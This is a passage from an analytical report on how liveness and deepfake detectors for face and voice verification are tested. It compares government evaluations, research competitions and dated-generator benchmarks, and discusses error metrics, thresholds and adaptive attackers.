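NIST's approach has a different weakness. A bank can look up a developer's miss rate for Type 4, but it can't tell whether Type 4 is a serious threat to its own service, because NIST withheld the descriptions of the attack types. NIST did this partly to discourage developers from tuning their software to particular attacks, which makes sense for the test.

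### Why the results do not show a trend

Compared by year, the three tests could support the conclusion that liveness detection is getting worse or that it is getting better. In 2023, four algorithms missed none of the ordinary, unzoomed photographs. In 2024, two passive systems stopped every attack of any kind, but in 2025 no passive system did. However, Paravision's APCER fell from 3.3% in 2024 to 1.7% in 2025.

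Neither conclusion is sound. Paravision's BPCER rose over the same period, from 0.3% to about 0.5%. Making the threshold slightly stricter would produce the same pattern of fewer missed attacks and more false alarms, without improving the detector. The detector may have improved, but two data points aren't enough to show that it did.

The entrants also changed. NIST accepted prototypes from anyone, while RIVR selected participants from applicants. A vendor that did badly one year could skip the next, and a strong newcomer could raise the best score even if no existing product had improved.

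The attacks also differ between tests, even when they share a label. Facephi's description of the 2024 test puts videos played on a screen in Class B, while Paravision's description of the 2025 test puts screen replays in Class A. NIST used numbered types that match neither scheme. The pictures came from a fixed camera in 2023 and from phones in the DHS tests, and DHS found that the phone affects the error rate.

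The two tests also set different limits on false alarms. NIST moved each algorithm's threshold until it flagged exactly 1% of genuine pictures (a BPCER of 1%), then counted the attacks it missed. RIVR accepted any BPCER up to 5%. The same algorithm could get a far lower APCER under RIVR's rule, as CyberLink's did in NIST's data.

To measure a trend, a tester would have to run old and new versions of the same products on the same attacks, or the same version on old and new attacks. The three tests don't allow that comparison, but in each of them the gap between the best products and the rest was very large.

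### RIVR-2 and the first deepfake test

Kimery (2026), in *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*, reported in September that DHS was preparing to test generated faces directly by extending the rally to deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents. Companies apply in stages, for document validation, selfie matching, attack detection and "deepfake data sharing".

*DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing* (Singal, October 2026) reported that the new round, RIVR-2, uses tougher datasets and has benchmarks for deepfake detection as well as for presentation attacks. As of early December 2026, DHS has published no results from RIVR-2. It plans to name vendors in the following round, RIVR-3.

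A separate deepfake benchmark could measure the share of generated faces that a product misses, a figure that injection certificates don't include. DHS could publish this figure for many products at once.

The meaning of the error rate will depend on how the deepfakes reach the software. If DHS supplies them as files, the error rate will measure only the content check, and a product that relies on blocking the data path may score worse than it would perform in service. If testers play the deepfakes on a screen in front of a phone, a product could detect the screen without having to judge the face. The phrase "data sharing" may mean that DHS will supply files, but it could equally refer to a collection of samples for developers.

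The tougher datasets will make the 2026 results harder to compare with those of 2025. If more systems fail, the attacks may have improved, or DHS may have chosen harder ones. Rerunning the 2025 versions of P9, A5 and A2 would help distinguish between these explanations.

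## Research competitions for face and voice

Research competitions publish a list of the attacks used, how often each entry missed each attack, and roughly how the detectors work. Certificates and government tests mostly leave these details out. University groups and companies both take part, usually with research software rather than finished products.

The organisers collect genuine samples and attacks, keep the labels secret and announce a ranking rule. Teams build detectors that score every test sample, and the organisers rank the teams by applying the rule to the detectors' errors.

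In some competitions, every team trains on the same data, so the results mostly reflect the quality of their methods. In others, teams use whatever data they have, which is closer to commercial practice and favours companies with large private collections. Organisers may run the software themselves on files the teams never see, or send out the test files without labels and ask for scores back. Sending out the files is cheaper, but it lets teams study them before submitting scores.

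A competition can also be too easy to show how good the detectors are, as happened in a 2020 challenge built on CelebA-Spoof, a collection of 625,537 face pictures. The organisers put different people in the training and test sets but otherwise kept the two alike. According to *Review of Face Presentation Attack Detection Competitions* (2021), the top three of 19 teams all scored 100% on the measure used to rank them. Each had combined at least five kinds of neural network, with no limit on size.

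### LivDet-Face from 2021 to 2026

LivDet-Face, a series run by Clarkson University and partners, is harder to prepare for. The organisers supply no official training set, test the software themselves and hold back most of the test material.

Thirty teams registered for the competition's first edition in 2021. They submitted ten algorithms for still images and six for video, but the organisers, Purnapatra, Smalt and colleagues, could get only six of the still-image algorithms and five of the video ones to run. They also offered an online platform where researchers could compare later detectors with the winners, which allows the kind of repeat comparison that the DHS tests lack.

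The 2024 edition of LivDet-Face had nine image algorithms, seven video algorithms and one complete hardware system. *Face Liveness Detection Competition (LivDet-Face)* (Igene, Hossain and colleagues, 2024) describes a test set of 17,512 images and 16,291 videos, with nine attack species that included prints, screen replays, several kinds of mask, pictures projected onto flat surfaces or masks, and bobblehead models of real people. The organisers didn't tell competitors about two of the nine, high-quality 3D masks and replayed videos.

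The published figures for 2026 come from the winners' announcements. Incode (2026) reports that 11 teams submitted 19 image algorithms, 11 video algorithms and one system, and faced ten attack species. Mitek (2026) announced that it took the top three places for images, but gave no error rates. *Mitek’s passive liveness impresses in biometric image benchmark* (Jadhav, 2026) confirms who organised the test.

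| Category | Entries | Winner | ACER | Winner's worst species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 image | 9 | anonymous | 4.93% | flat projection, 35% missed |
| 2024 video | 7 | anonymous | 4.13% | flat projection, 27% missed |
| 2024 system | 1 | Dermalog | 3.12% | high-quality 3D mask, 30% missed |
| 2026 image | 19 | Mitek | not announced | not announced |
| 2026 video | 11 | Incode | 4.74% | not announced |

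Incode names high-quality 3D masks and skin-tone masks with hair as the toughest categories in 2026, but doesn't report how many of these its own entry missed. This omission matters because in 2024 an entry with an average classification error rate (ACER) below 5% still missed one type of attack a third of the time. The small rise in the winning video score, from 4.13% to 4.74%, doesn't show that detection got worse, because the attacks changed.

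Dermalog's result is based on very few samples. Its camera, which has a thermal sensor, missed five of 80 attacks and flagged none of 33 genuine presentations. By the Rule of 3, its false alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%. Three of the five misses were among the ten presentations of high-quality masks. Igene and colleagues attribute the mask errors mainly to masks warmed to body temperature.

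The 2024 attack species did not include a generated face. The replayed videos showed real people, and the attacks that Incode and Mitek name for 2026 are also physical. LivDet-Face is therefore good evidence about masks, prints and screens, but only indirect evidence about deepfakes. In its announcement, Incode describes the winning entry as built to detect "physical spoofing attempts", but blurs the distinction a little by adding that the same principle powers its deepfake product.

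### How the ranking rule picks the winner

LivDet-Face ranks entries by ACER, the average of the two error rates, at a threshold of 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. Teams know the threshold in advance. If the software fails to process a sample, the organisers count the failure as a correct rejection if the sample is an attack and as an error if it comes from a genuine user.

In 2024 the anonymous winner of the image category beat ID R&D's entry, IDLiveFace, by 0.6 percentage points. The table also includes a version of ACER, calculated from the rates Igene and colleagues published, that uses the worst species instead of the average.

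| 2024 image entry | Average APCER | Worst species | BPCER | ACER (average) | ACER (worst species) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | 8.52% | 35.07% | 1.34% | 4.93% | 18.2% |
| IDLiveFace | 0.46% | 2.42% | 10.60% | 5.53% | 6.5% |
| West Virginia University, version 2 | 0.88% | 14.44% | 18.93% | 9.90% | 16.7% |

With the worst-species version, IDLiveFace wins easily and the anonymous entry drops to fifth, behind all three West Virginia University entries. If the organisers had ranked by the worst species alone, the winner would have come eighth out of nine, behind a University of Ljubljana entry that flagged 98% of genuine users.

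At the threshold the organisers set, each of the top two entries meets one fixed limit and misses another. IDLiveFace stays within FIDO's limit of 7% per species, even without a face match to help it, while the anonymous entry far exceeds that limit. DHS's 2025 rally allowed at most 5% false alarms, and of the two, only the anonymous entry would have qualified.

The average also depends on how many samples of each species the organisers collected. Replays made up 8,510 of the 15,277 attack images, and silicone masks only 141. In the video category, one West Virginia entry had an average APCER of about 2% but missed 59% of silicone masks and 40% of bobbleheads, so a buyer worried about masks would learn almost nothing from the average.

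A fixed threshold is realistic, but it can make a good detector appear to perform very badly if its scores are on the wrong scale. Igene and colleagues suggest that some of the high false alarm rates came from failures to find a face or from quality checks, which would be a fault in the surrounding software and perhaps easy to fix.

ACER can rank detectors differently from a test at a stricter operating point. In a 2020 challenge on faces from different ethnic groups, the second-placed team had a lower ACER (4.84%) than the third-placed team (9.28%). But when the organisers allowed only one attack in 1,000 through, the third-placed team accepted significantly more genuine users.

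### Physical and digital attacks in one challenge

A separate series of competitions tests whether one detector can catch both fakes shown to a camera and forged files. The 2024 competition attracted 136 teams, according to *Unified Physical-Digital Attack Detection Challenge* (2024), and used 14 types of attack. The 2025 competition, held at the ICCV computer vision conference, used 54. *UniAttackData+* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists 18,250 genuine videos and 679,097 fakes of 2,875 people in the data. Fourteen of the attack types are physical and 40 are digital, including face swaps, fully generated faces and pictures altered to mislead a detector. About 92% of the fakes are digital.

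Teams trained on relatively simple attacks and were tested on more advanced ones. During development, they could repeatedly submit answers for a validation set and see their scores. The organisers then released the unlabelled test set, collected final answers and reran the finalists' code. The ACER threshold came from the development phase, so teams could not tune it on the test answers.

Twelve of the 137 teams reached the final. Their ACERs ranged from 0.144% to 32.81%, and the top three ranked in a different order on each measure. AUC, the area under the curve, is the chance that a detector rates a random genuine sample as more genuine than a random attack.

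| Team | ACER | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facevengers (Tencent and Shanghai Jiao Tong University) | **0.144%** | 99.93% | 99.71% |
| TeleAI | 0.178% | **99.99%** | 99.64% |
| AKLab (Akuvox) | 0.53% | 99.46% | **99.97%** |

Ma and colleagues don't list APCER and BPCER separately, but the table gives enough to estimate them. Facevengers' ACER of 0.144% means that its two error rates add up to 0.288%, and its accuracy means that it misclassified 0.29% of all samples. Both can be true only if nearly every test sample was an attack and nearly every error was a missed attack. AKLab's two rates add up to 1.06%, yet it misclassified only 0.03% of samples, so it must have missed hardly any attacks and flagged about 1% of genuine users. The third-placed team therefore let through roughly a tenth as many attacks as the winner, and many banks would accept 1% false alarms in exchange for that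 reduction.

A bank couldn't use AKLab's method, though, because the method relied on the test set itself, and a bank has to judge each applicant on arrival, without waiting to see which faces cluster together. The team compared the unlabelled test samples with 13 samples it knew to be genuine, and labelled the 100 closest as genuine. The rules banned training on test data, but the organisers evidently did not regard this as training. The published equal error rates don't help settle the ranking, because several are too high to be compatible with the same teams' AUCs.

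The detectors received the digital fakes as files, so the challenge measures how well software judges content when there is no visible trace of a screen to reveal the fake. Certificates for injection testing usually lack that evidence. The best results are very good, but half of the finalists had ACERs above 11%. The published ranking has no breakdown by attack type, so a reader can't tell how the winner did on face swaps separately from the much larger set of digital fakes.

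### ASVspoof 5, a test with speech altered to mislead detectors

Voice researchers have run the ASVspoof competitions since 2015. ASV stands for automatic speaker verification, which means recognising customers by their voices. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 53 teams. This edition used almost 2,000 people who had recorded themselves reading audiobooks on their own equipment, whereas earlier editions used about 100 speakers in studio conditions.

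One track tested detectors alone and another tested detection together with speaker verification. Each track had a closed condition, in which teams could train detectors only on the supplied data, and an open condition, which also allowed models pretrained on large outside speech datasets. None of the 16 attacks in the test appeared in the training data.

Seven of the 16 attacks were adversarial, meaning that the organisers' collaborators had altered synthetic speech to mislead the detector, the speaker verification system or both. Every team faced the same recordings, whereas an adaptive attacker would tailor the alterations to a particular entry.

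The alterations hurt performance most in the closed condition. One alteration aimed at detectors substantially raised errors on a type of synthetic speech that the better half of entries had otherwise handled more easily. Another, aimed at speaker verification, raised the median error cost of the better complete systems by more than 0.1; the best overall cost in that condition was 0.28. The best stand-alone detector in the closed condition, however, did better on two of the altered attacks. In the open condition, large pretrained models cut errors on every kind of attack and greatly narrowed the gap between altered and ordinary synthetic speech.

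The hardest attack to detect in the closed condition was an old system that joins fragments of recorded speech. Developers who concentrate on the latest generators can evidently leave their detectors vulnerable to older ones. Compression also made detection harder, especially with neural codecs, which use a neural network to shrink the audio. These codecs leave traces in genuine speech that resemble those of synthesis, so a detector that looks for such traces will flag honest callers.

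#### From equal error rate to cost

Earlier editions ranked stand-alone detectors by equal error rate, which weights both errors equally and uses a threshold that nobody could know before the test. ASVspoof 5 instead used a detection cost function (DCF). In the terms used for face checks, it is:

DCF = β × BPCER + APCER

The organisers' error costs and assumed attack rate gave β ≈ 1.90, so the rate of rejecting genuine speakers (BPCER) counts nearly twice as much as the rate of accepting fakes (APCER). A detector that accepts everything has a cost of 1. A detector with an APCER of 10% and a BPCER of 2% has a cost of 0.138. Swapping the two rates raises the cost to 0.21, although their average (ACER) is 6% in both cases.

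The weight comes from a simple formula:

β = (cost of rejecting a genuine user × share of genuine users) ÷ (cost of accepting an attack × share of attacks)

A service can use its own figures, which may change which entry comes out best. Of the two leading image entries in LivDet-Face 2024, the anonymous one has the lower cost if β is above about 0.87, and IDLiveFace does if β is below that. If attacks made up 1% of sessions, IDLiveFace would be the better choice for a service that loses more than about 114 times as much by accepting an attack as by turning away a customer, which might well be true of a bank that opens credit accounts.

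ASVspoof's main ranking still used the threshold that gave each entry its lowest detection cost on the test data. Wang and colleagues therefore also calculated the cost at a threshold set beforehand, −log(1.90), or about −0.64. At that threshold, the winner of the open condition for stand-alone detectors would have accepted every recording, including the fakes, because its scores all fell between 0 and 1. The third-placed team had scaled its scores properly and did well on both measures. Wang and colleagues found that a simple rescaling of the winner's scores dramatically improved its results, so the fault was easy to fix.

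### Voice competitions since ASVspoof 5

*A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) criticises ASVspoof 5 for uncertain labels on crowdsourced recordings and for attack methods that the organisers only partly disclosed, which makes the results harder to reproduce. The second criticism involves a trade-off, because keeping attack methods secret also benefits a test.

Later competitions have added conditions that ASVspoof 5 covered only in part. *RADAR Challenge 2026* (2026) used genuine and fake speech in four languages, altered by the kinds of processing that audio undergoes on media platforms. The organisers told teams about the languages but not the regional dialects. Teams that did well in development did not consistently do well in the blind test, according to a summary of *RADAR Challenge 2026*. The organisers went back to equal error rate for simplicity and comparison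 with earlier work, so their ranking doesn't reflect how well teams set their thresholds.

Background sound had already proved difficult for detectors in ADD, a 2022 Mandarin challenge. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) reports that the lowest equal error rates were above 20% on good synthetic speech mixed with noise and music. *AT-ADD*, a challenge planned for ACM Multimedia 2026, extends testing beyond speech to other audio, including music.

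The ImageCLEF 2026 deepfake task comes closest to a contest between attackers and defenders. According to *Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), some teams had to produce 480 fake utterances in the voices of 16 people, and the organisers scored the fakes on quality and on how well they evaded detectors. Those fakes then went into the test for the detection teams, who didn't know which generators their rivals had used. The attackers had a reason to find weaknesses, which an organiser assembling a dataset may not have. But the test's difficulty depends on how good the attacking teams are, so scores from different years would be hard to compare.

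### Who enters, and what a win predicts

Most teams that register never appear in the results. In the 2025 combined face challenge, 12 of 137 teams reached the final. More than 60 registered for RADAR, and 20 submitted final scores. Some teams probably lost interest, but others may have withdrawn after poor results in development, so the teams in the published results are likely to be better than the full group that registered.

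Companies may also have other reasons to stay away, such as the 2025 face challenge's requirement that prizewinners release their code. LivDet-Face, like DHS, lets entrants hide their names, and buyers still cannot tell whose software won both algorithm categories in 2024.

The competitions include almost no active checks or special hardware. LivDet-Face's category for complete systems had one entry in 2024 and one in 2026, probably because a company must supply equipment and the organisers must attack it by hand. The results therefore mostly describe passive software. A team can submit several versions, so Mitek's three top places in 2026 show that it has strong software but are not three independent successes.

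Past results suggest that a high place in one competition only weakly predicts performance in the next test. ID R&D did badly on some attacks in NIST's 2023 evaluation, then stopped every attack in the 2024 DHS demonstration. It came second for images in LivDet-Face 2024 and fourth in the 2025 combined challenge, with an ACER of 2.10%. Incode came sixth in that challenge, with an ACER of 8.11%, and won the LivDet-Face video category the following year. The companies may have entered different software each time, and the attacks certainly differed.

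Voice detectors also tended to do worse on data from outside the competition. After ASVspoof 5, the organisers invited the teams behind the five best stand-alone detectors in the open condition to try them on other collections of speech. Four teams did so, and their equal error rates, which had been 3% to 4% in the competition, rose above 10% in all but one case.

A win is still useful to a buyer because it shows that a team can build software that handles attacks the team could not fully prepare for. But the score applies only to one piece of software at one threshold. The buyer should ask whether the winning entry is the version on sale and whether it runs fast enough for live customers.

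## Measuring performance as new generators appear

A detector that wins a competition in June may be used in December against a face-swap program that wasn't available when the detector was trained. To measure how well it would work then, a tester has to control which generators' output was in its training data. Published tests differ greatly in how they do this, so a detector with a 1% error rate in one test can be worse at handling new generators than a detector with a 10% error rate in another.

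### Known attacks, unseen datasets and later generators

The easiest test uses held-out samples of known attacks. Researchers collect genuine and fake videos, train a detector on some and test it on the rest. The test videos are new to the detector, but they come from the same cameras, rooms and attack methods as the training videos. A low error rate shows that the detector learned to sort this collection. It may have learned what a fake face looks like, or only how the laboratory's screen appears under its lamps.

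In a cross-dataset test, researchers train a detector on one dataset and test it on another that somebody else recorded. A detector that relied on the lighting in the first laboratory will do badly. However, the attacks in the second dataset needn't be newer, since even a dataset from 2012 can be unseen by a detector built in 2026.

A time-ordered test freezes the detector on a set date, then runs it on fakes from generators released later. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes one such design, AI-GenBench, which trains detectors on fakes from generators released before a cutoff date, tests them on fakes from generators released after it, and then moves the cutoff forward. The date has to apply to everything the developer can adjust, including the threshold. If a developer trains a detector in January but chooses its threshold after looking at July's fakes, the result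 doesn't measure how well the January detector would have handled them.

### Foundation models on unseen datasets

A foundation model is a large model, trained on a very broad collection such as hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the web, that others adapt to narrower tasks. Liveness datasets are small, so a detector built on a foundation model might depend less on the quirks of one laboratory's data. Three studies from 2026 tested this on the same four public datasets (MSU-MFSD, CASIA-FASD, Replay-Attack and OULU-NPU), which date from 2012 to 2017 and contain mostly printed photographs and screen replays.

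Lorenz, George and Marcel (2026), in *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection*, trained a single-layer classifier on top of each of 24 pretrained image models, which they left unchanged. They trained on one dataset at a time and tested on all four. A month later, Otroshi Shahreza, Khan and colleagues (2026), from the same Swiss institute, Idiap, published a larger study, *Foundation and Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Presentation and Morph Attack*. They used 30 image models and also adapted the models themselves by training a small number of added weights. Both studies report ACER, the average of the two error rates, at a threshold chosen on development data. Random guessing would give an ACER of 50%.

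| Detector | ACER, same dataset | ACER, other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| InternViT-6B, unchanged | 1.6% | 32.0% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, unchanged | 12.6% | 31.6% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, adapted | 0.4% | 19.8% |
| FLIP-MCL, a specialist built on CLIP | 0.7% | 22.9% |
| DeepPixBiS, an older specialist | 3.4% | 43.1% |

Every detector in the table did far worse on datasets it wasn't trained on. When Lorenz and colleagues trained DeepPixBiS on Replay-Attack, it made no errors on that dataset's test videos, but its ACER on the other three datasets was between 47% and 61%. Random guessing would average 50%, so on at least one dataset the detector did worse than chance.

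Results on the home dataset were also of little use for choosing a model. After adaptation, many models had an ACER below 1% on that dataset, so the test could no longer distinguish them. InternViT-6B ranked first overall among the 30 unchanged models but 26th after adaptation. The choice of training data mattered at least as much as the choice of model. One adapted model averaged 3.5% across the four test sets when Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues trained it on Replay-Attack, and 21.4% when they trained it on OULU-NPU, which is larger and covers more phones.

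The researchers also asked 16 general-purpose multimodal chatbots to score each picture. The best had an average ACER of 31.1%, and several did no better than random guessing.

The third study is much more encouraging. In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Domain-Generalizable Face Anti-Spoofing*, Feng, Gallin-Martel and colleagues (2026) trained on three of the datasets and tested on the fourth. Their detector, built on the foundation model DINOv2, had an average error of 7.6%. Three methods that combine an image model with a language model averaged between 1.3% and 3.0%. Pretraining helped most when training data was scarce. Trained on only two datasets, the DINOv2 detector had errors of 8.3% and 12.1% on the other two. No earlier image-only method in the comparison got below 15% on either.

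FLIP's error rate is 3.0% in the comparison by Feng and colleagues and 22.9% in the Idiap study, on the same four datasets. Training on three datasets instead of one probably explains much of the difference. The choice of threshold can also matter. Feng and colleagues set the threshold for their own detector on the test data, at the point where its two error rates were equal, which a bank cannot do for future applicants. I would therefore treat these figures as evidence that broader training helps, but not as forecasts of an error rate in service.

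All three studies held out datasets rather than attack types, and none included a deepfake. Their results show how well a detector works with new cameras, rooms and printers, which a bank needs to know, but not how well it detects the output of a new face-swap program.

### Deepfakes that circulated in 2024

For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected fakes that were in circulation. Their 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images came from social media and from users of TrueMedia.org, a free service for checking suspicious media. They tested nine open-source detectors, three for each medium, and compared the results with the detectors' scores on the datasets used in the papers that introduced them.

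The main measure is again AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random genuine clip as more genuine than a random fake. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Below 0.5, the detector tends to rate fakes as more genuine than real clips. Because AUC needs no threshold, it is convenient for comparing detectors, but a bank can't tell from it how many attacks will get through at the threshold the bank uses.

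| AUC | Video | Audio | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source, original test data | 0.87–0.96 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.94–0.99 |
| Open-source, 2024 collection | 0.50–0.63 | 0.43–0.58 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Open-source, after retraining on part of the collection | 0.56–0.82 | 0.88–0.92 | 0.56–0.73 |
| Best commercial product, 2024 collection | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

People often quote the 50% fall in AUC for video given in the paper's abstract. The AUCs in its results imply a fall of about 41%, which is still large.

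New generators caused only part of the drop in performance. The 2024 collection also includes dozens of languages, background music and edits outside the face, and people tended to submit clips they couldn't judge. A narrower comparison, which comes closer to isolating the generator's effect, found that two of the video detectors were on average 21% less accurate on clips that appeared to come from diffusion models, a newer type of generator, than on other clips. After retraining, the gap shrank to about 5%. But Chandra and colleagues retrained on 60% of the collection and tested on the rest, so they measured the recovery on known attacks.

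The commercial products are closer to what a bank would buy. Chandra and colleagues used the versions available in December 2024, and the vendors hadn't seen the test data. The best video product missed 23% of the fakes and the best image product missed 29%. The audio result may make the products look better than they are, because when the labellers couldn't trace a clip's source, they labelled it fake only if at least two commercial detectors did.

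### Generators from 2025 and 2026

*DF26*, a benchmark published in September 2026, gives a release date for every generator. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) matched 271 real clips of people speaking in public with 2,420 clips from seven video generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. They tested nine detectors, all published in 2025 or 2026 but trained on FaceForensics++, a collection of face manipulations from 2019. The detectors had AUCs of 0.76 to 0.94 on an earlier benchmark, but only 0.44 to 0.70 on the new clips.

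The overall figures average over large differences between generators. GenD-PE was the best detector on average, and PwTF-DVD was one of the best on the earlier benchmark. The table gives their AUCs on clips generated from a text description.

| Generator | Released | GenD-PE | PwTF-DVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 | July 2025 | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | November 2025 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Wan 2.6 | December 2025 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
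| Veo 3.1 | January 2026 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | January 2026 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| Kling 3.0 | February 2026 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| LTX 2.3 | March 2026 | 0.71 | 0.64 |

Neither column falls steadily with time. GenD-PE did worst on the oldest generator in the set, and PwTF-DVD did better on the two newest than on the two before them. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) reports a similar result. Across 21 generators from 2016 to 2024, newer ones were somewhat harder to detect, but the correlation was only −0.30, which could easily be chance with so few generators. A generator's release date shows that a developer couldn't have trained on it, but only weakly predicts how hard its fakes will be to detect.

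Retraining on new material had mixed results too. Shykula and colleagues retrained GenD-PE on HunyuanVideo clips instead of the 2019 data. Its AUC rose from 0.77 to 0.96 on Veo and from 0.67 to 0.97 on Grok, stayed about the same on Kling, and fell from 0.87 to 0.67 on LTX clips that started from a real picture. Retraining it on LTX clips instead lowered its average across all the generators. A vendor's statement that it has "retrained on the latest deepfakes" is therefore of little use without results for each generator.

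These clips are silent, five seconds long and entirely generated, so they differ from selfie sessions in which software changes only the face. The detectors were also trained only on data from 2019 or earlier, so the benchmark tests detectors that have gone without updates more than those a vendor updates every few months.

Two studies look at shorter gaps. Richings, Leblanc and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection*, built a detector with an AUC above 0.998 on current deepfakes. The share it caught fell by more than 30% on fakes made with techniques from six months later. *Revisiting Deepfake Detection* (2025) took image generators in chronological order and retrained detectors at each step. Its results, averaged over 618 training set-ups, imply an AUC of only about 0.59 on the next generator.

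### Broader training and combined detectors

Newer training data isn't always better. *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks* (2025) compared models trained on datasets from 2019, 2021 and 2025. The model trained on the varied 2019 data matched or beat the one trained on the 2025 data across a wider range of tests, including many recent ones. The paper recommends training on old and new fakes together, which seems right, since criminals don't stop using a program when a better one comes out. A detector from the paper's own GenD family also performed best on DF26, but its overall AUC there was 0.70. A detector can therefore transfer better than its rivals and still be far too weak for a bank.

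Combining detectors, which reduced errors in NIST's 2023 test, is another way to improve transfer. It might also help with new generators, because in the DF26 results PwTF-DVD was strong on Wan 2.2, where GenD-PE was weak, and the reverse was true on Veo. But simply adding their scores could make detection worse on Veo clips, where PwTF-DVD usually rated the fake as more genuine than the real one. Shykula and colleagues didn't test combinations, and the NIST result came from a single set of attacks, so neither shows how long the benefit lasts.

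### Live challenges against two face-swap tools

A service can also try to get more evidence from each applicant without retraining anything. Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, tested this at Brno University of Technology. Six volunteers took part in 108 live sessions. In 36 they appeared as themselves, and in 72 they used one of two public face-swap tools to impersonate 24 other people. In each session, the volunteer held still for two seconds and then performed a random series of actions, such as turning the head, smiling or covering part of the face. The detector had not been trained on output from either tool.

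The detector's AUC for whole sessions was 0.878 while the volunteers held still and 0.988 averaged over the active challenges. Pairing each of the 72 attacks with each of the 36 genuine sessions gives 2,592 pairs, so the detector ranked about 316 pairs in the wrong order when the volunteers held still and about 31 for the active challenges.

Some of that gain may come from using more footage. A score averaged over five or more actions is steadier than one from a single two-second segment, whatever the person is doing. Firc and colleagues also compared single actions with holding still. Head movements raised the AUC from 0.847 to 0.927 against one tool and from 0.910 to 0.943 against the other, but the confidence intervals for both gains included zero.

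Against one of the tools, detection was worse when people covered part of the face (AUC 0.840) than when they held still (0.910). This was the only difference for a single type of challenge whose interval excluded zero, and Firc and colleagues call it exploratory because they made eight such comparisons. It still matters because NIST suggests asking applicants on video calls to pass an object in front of the face. A challenge that exposed older software may be less useful against newer tools, so challenges need dated tests, as detectors do.

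Attack sessions also took a median of one second longer to satisfy the check. Response time alone gave an AUC of 0.732, and it was most informative when people covered part of the face. But the delay includes the time the software needed to alter the video, so response time could become less informative as software gets faster.

Six people are too few to support general error rates. Even if the method had worked on all six, it could still fail for as many as 39% of people, by the calculation used earlier for zero misses. All six also came from the same broad ethnic group. The complete system, which combined several signals, missed 2 of the 72 attacks (an APCER of 2.8%) and flagged 4 of the 36 genuine sessions (a BPCER of 11.1%). Firc and colleagues give no comparable result for a single detector, so the study doesn't show how much combining the signals contributed.

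### Reading a dated-attack table

In an invented example, a vendor finalizes a detector in January, a new face-swap program appears in July, and the vendor releases an update in December. A tester sets each version's threshold so that it flags 1% of genuine users, then counts the attacks each version misses.

| Attacks missed at BPCER = 1% | January's attacks | July's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Detector fixed in January | 3% | 18% |
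| Update released in December | not yet measured | 4% |

The rise from 3% to 18% shows how much worse the old detector performs on the new program. The fall from 18% to 4% shows that the vendor can recover most of the lost performance once it has samples. The update arrived five months after the program, and customers had the 18% version until then. The empty cell also matters because retraining can make a detector worse at something it used to catch, as GenD-PE's results on LTX show.

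Keeping BPCER fixed makes the two rows comparable, because a stricter threshold then can't explain the fall. The genuine videos should also be recent, since customers change their phones.

Any single score from this table could mislead. In December the vendor can truthfully advertise a 4% miss rate on the latest attacks. A tester who runs the old detector on a collection with nine January attacks for every July attack would find a 4.5% miss rate, and might conclude that the detector hardly needed an update.

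The delay can matter more than the quality of the update. If criminals make 1,000 attempts a month with the new program, 900 succeed before the update arrives. After the update, 40 would succeed each month, so it would take almost two years for another 900 to succeed.

Now suppose that an equally troublesome program appears every six months and criminals always switch to the newest one. The average miss rate is:

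(months before the update × old miss rate + months after it × new miss rate) ÷ 6

With a five-month delay, the average miss rate is (5 × 18% + 1 × 4%) ÷ 6, or 15.7%. If the vendor halves the miss rate after each update from 4% to 2%, the average falls only to 15.3%. If the rate after each update stays at 4% but the vendor delivers the update after one month, the average falls to 6.3%.

None of the benchmarks described here measures this delay for a commercial product. A buyer can roughly estimate it by asking the vendor when it first obtained samples from a particular generator, when it released a version trained on them, and when that version reached customers. The last date can be much later than the others if the detector is part of an app that customers must update themselves.

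## Whether fixed tests stay valid when attackers adapt

A new face-swap program may defeat a liveness check that its makers have never heard of. An attacker who studies one particular service is harder to test for, because he keeps what works and drops what doesn't, looking for the most effective attack within his limits of time, money, skill and number of tries. A fixed test estimates how often a product misses a set of attacks that the tester chose in advance, so a product can do badly against this attacker even when its good test result is correct.

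### Average error and the attacker's best attack

A low miss rate is less reassuring when an attacker can try repeatedly, even if the attacker learns nothing from failed tries. If each try has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 tries succeeds is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

An attacker who learns from his attempts can do much better than one who doesn't. Suppose a tester tries 20 attack species equally often, and the product misses every attack from one species and none from the other 19. The average miss rate is 5%. An attacker who tries each species once will get in within 20 tries, and after 10 or 11 on average. He can then get in every time by repeating the species that worked, and so can anyone he tells about it.

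Let m(a) be the miss rate for attack a, S the set of n attacks in the test, and B the set of all attacks the attacker has the resources to carry out.

average error on the test = sum of m(a) over S ÷ n

worst error on the test = largest m(a) in S

worst-case error = largest m(a) in B

If the attacker can carry out every attack in S, the worst-case error is at least as high as the worst error on the test, apart from sampling error. A bad result therefore stays informative as long as the product stays the same. But the worst-case error can be much higher than the test shows, because S leaves out most of B, so a good result puts no upper limit on what an attacker can achieve.

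*Optimizing DINOv2 with Registers for Face Anti-Spoofing* (2025) reports results for the worst attack type instead of the average, but this can't account for attacks outside the test.

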